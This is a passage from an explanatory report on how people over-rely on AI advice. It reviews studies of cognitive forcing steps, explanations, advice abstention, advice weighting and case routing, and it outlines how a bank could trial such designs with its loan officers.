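The forcing steps prevented some of the harm from wrong suggestions, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without an AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with a forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right. Judging by the averages, they probably picked the right ingredient on about 67 per cent of those questions, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once. If the gain when the AI is wrong and the loss when it is right are both real, a forcing step would improve overall accuracy when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and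 reduce it when the AI is wrong less often.

The three steps worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than a short wait. People rated the system as more complex with a forcing step than without one (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but those differences were not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more on the task as a whole, but they and other people improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient.

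Later results are mixed. Agudo and colleagues found with their criminal cases that people who first make an independent judgement may still change it after seeing the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *Who Does What?*, some researchers have found that such steps can make automation bias worse.

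The question people must answer before judging an AI's work may affect how much they overrely on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that showed its plan along with a draft. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. People thought the what-if question was more helpful, so an organisation that chose by asking its staff would probably pick the less effective question. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse.

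*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) reports a radiology experiment in which requiring a provisional decision before showing the AI's output did not lengthen the task, though participants who had to make one considered the AI's advice less useful. Patients had more trust in an AI-assisted diagnosis when the doctor looked at the images first. A hospital might therefore accept some complaints from its doctors, but a company selling to the public has less room to do so. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher who expects professionals to tolerate demanding systems but says that consumers typically abandon them.

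### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people notice when the AI's reasoning is wrong, but they can also make the AI look competent, which gives people a reason not to check it.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities by asking 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone received advice from an AI, and about half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to that advice. The AI was normally right 98 per cent of the time, but the researchers altered its input data so that half of the advice was wrong. Participants never learned how well they or the AI had done.

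Over the 12 tasks, people gave up a right answer on the AI's advice 1.0 times on average and corrected a wrong one 0.6 times. Those who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the result, and people who held either belief more strongly gave up more right answers. But among people with similar beliefs about the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people scrutinize an AI but also encourage them to rely on it too much, and that the second effect was larger.

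The evidence that explanations caused overreliance is weak. Participants were randomly assigned to see explanations or not, but how transparent or competent they found the AI was not randomized. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was only 0.105, or roughly 0.3 extra mistakes in 12 tasks, and could be due to chance. The correlation between seeing explanations and trusting the AI's competence was just as weak. The AI was also no more accurate than a coin toss, so following it more was likely to hurt people's decisions. With an accurate AI, the same increase in reliance might have helped.

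*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites work showing that explanations can make people rely more on an AI's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. It also cites work in which people understood the AI better but did not change how they relied on it.

Explanations are more useful when they make checking an answer easier than working it out. In the five studies in *AI Watchdog*, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when they did this. If the bank's software shows the payslip line it used for an applicant's income, the officer can see in seconds whether it misread the figure. A chart showing that income added four points to the applicant's risk doesn't help her find that mistake.

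In the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. The researchers expected that showing only part of an explanation would make people think. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, perhaps because a complete path or correction is easy to check at a glance.

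Explanations seem to do little to get people to use AI, judging by the bike-rental experiment. The best argument for including them is that the microloan evaluators needed both the AI's reasons and extra facts to improve on it.

### Advisers that sometimes give no advice

An AI could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong or of little use. People would then have fewer suggestions to evaluate and see fewer bad ones. They might also think more for themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong, and that paying them for accuracy only partly restored this willingness.

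Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react when an AI gives no advice. They asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two equally good options and two or three worse ones. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could then switch.

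The AI advised one group on every decision. The other group read that their AI would advise only when its advice was judged beneficial, and for two decisions it displayed "No advice available." Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
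|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 people | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The confident people followed advice more after using the AI that sometimes withheld it. The others followed it slightly less, though that drop could be due to chance. Across everyone, the two changes almost exactly cancelled out, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that withholding advice made no difference. People's actual accuracy did not change the effect.

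Having the AI sometimes give no advice seems to have kept confident people from losing interest in its advice. When their own first answer was wrong, they initially took the advice about 60 per cent of the time in both groups. Later, they took it 41 per cent of the time with the AI that always advised and 67 per cent with the AI that sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own opinion. Confident people reported less mental effort with the AI that sometimes abstained, but in the researchers' analysis this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

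Useless suggestions may explain some of the rest. On two decisions, the AI that always advised told people who had already chosen a good option to switch to the other good one. The researchers found no sign that people who faced more disagreement became less receptive, but they had few confident participants to test this on.

An exploratory analysis suggests that abstaining also helped confident people reach more right answers. However, all the advice in this experiment was sound, and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it. The experiment therefore couldn't measure the main benefit of abstaining, that people see less bad advice, or the risk that people who become more receptive will accept more of the bad advice that remains.

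A real system needs a rule for when to withhold advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) proposes giving advice only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. That requires knowing something about the person's mistakes as well as the AI's. A rule based only on the AI's confidence would fail with a model like GPT-5-mini, which was about as confident when wrong as when right.

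### Adjusting only for what the AI does not know

People should depart from an algorithm's answer when they have useful information it lacks, and follow it closely otherwise. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people instead tend to average their own estimate with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have such information. The researchers call this "naïve advice weighting".

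Suppose the bank's software values two similar houses at €300,000 each, and the loan officer would value such a house at €280,000. The first house is worth €300,000, and she knows nothing special about it. In the second, she has seen damp that will cost €40,000 to repair, so she estimates its value at €240,000, but it is worth €260,000. If she always averages her estimate with the software's, she values the first house at €290,000 and the second at €270,000. She has relied on the software too little for the first house and too much for the second. She would have valued both correctly if she had started from the software's figure and subtracted only the cost of repairs.

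In the first of three experiments, people forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Naïve weighting increased their errors by 20 to 61 per cent. In the second, people learned which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and errors fell by 25 per cent. In the third, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's forecast using only their private information, which reduced errors by 34 per cent.

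Knowing which facts the software had used could also have helped the radiologists in the MIT-led experiment, who treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as new evidence although they had looked at the same image. A list of facts is easier to produce than an explanation of a neural network's reasoning, and it shows officers what they most need to know, which is whether the software has already taken the damp into account.

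*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much an algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it lacks, rather than asking for their own forecast. The paper proves that this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. For example, a bank's form could ask an officer how much to adjust the algorithm's valuation of a house for damp that the algorithm doesn't know about. She might misjudge the effect of the damp, but if she valued the whole house herself, she could also misjudge its size, location and condition.

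The approach works only if people recognise which of their information is new and useful. An officer may count twenty years of experience as private information and lower every score she dislikes. Loan officers at the Chinese small-business lender added less value when they came from the borrower's home town, so local knowledge can bring favouritism. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), even a person with genuine private information can make worse decisions with the AI's help if she combines that information badly with the AI's recommendation.

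Officers would probably accept the arrangement because they could still change the result, and the forecasting experiments found that even a little control makes people more likely to use an algorithm. But an officer who has nothing to add to most files may come to feel that she is only there to confirm the results.

### Sending only selected cases to a person

If people combine their judgement with an AI's badly, an organisation could give each case to either a person or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this for most X-rays. In the abstract of an early version of their study, they make an exception if radiologists' mistakes in using the AI can be corrected (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023).

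The benefit depends on which cases go to a person. Suppose the bank's software makes 100 errors in 1,000 files. The bank sends the 200 files with the lowest confidence scores to an officer, who doesn't see the software's answer and gets 20 per cent of them wrong. If those files contain 60 of the software's errors, her 40 errors replace them and the total falls to 80. If the scores don't predict errors, the 200 files contain about 20 of the software's errors, and the total rises to about 120.

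If the officer reviewed only 200 of the 1,000 files, she could spend five times as long on each and would be less likely to fall into the habit of approving everything. But the other 800 applicants would get an automated decision, which participants in the vignette studies liked least. In the EU, the bank would usually have to let those applicants ask for human intervention. Because the officer would have the final say on only 200 files, this design gives up much of what makes an advisory role acceptable.

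The recommendation for X-rays is based on a calculation, not a trial of the new arrangement. In the closest large trial, the Swedish one, the AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but at least one still read every mammogram.

### Testing a design before adopting it

Few of these experiments measured willingness to use AI, accuracy and cost together. None can predict how a particular bank's officers will behave with the bank's own software, but the bank can find out by running a trial.

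The bank should give officers the same software and randomly assign how they can use it. Some might see the score at the top of the file, some might record their own estimate before seeing it, and some might be able to change the score only by naming a fact it leaves out. Another group should work without the software, and the bank should also run the software alone on the same files. Assigning whole officers to a design, rather than individual files, prevents habits learned under one design from affecting results under another, but it requires more officers.

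The bank should then plant errors for which it knows the right answer, such as a misread income, and count how many each group catches. Planted errors should resemble the software's real mistakes and be about as rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment that had far more wrong suggestions than a good system would produce. If an officer misses a planted error, the bank has to stop it before it affects an applicant.

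For a trial like this to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between officers who catch 40 per cent of errors and officers who catch 60 per cent, the bank needs about 95 planted errors in each group. If one file in 30 contains a planted error, each group needs about 2,850 files. Detecting a difference between 40 and 50 per cent takes about four times as many. These figures assume that the errors are independent, so the bank should spread them across many officers.

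For every loan application, the bank should record the software's recommendation, the officer's decision, her reason for any override, the time she took and what happened to the loan. It can then count how often her overrides corrected an error and how often they introduced one. Because nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, the bank could use past loans with known results, though these include only people it once approved. It could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, accepting some losses to find out whether they repay.

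The bank should compare each design's accuracy with that of officers alone and the software alone. If it is allowed to automate the decision, it also has to decide whether any gain in accuracy over the software alone is worth the officers' time.

The bank should also check how many officers still choose to open the score after three months. It should look at confident and less confident officers separately, as Wolczynski and colleagues advise, because a design can win over one group and put off the other. It should repeat the trial whenever the software improves substantially, since officers who improved the old version's decisions may make the new version's worse.
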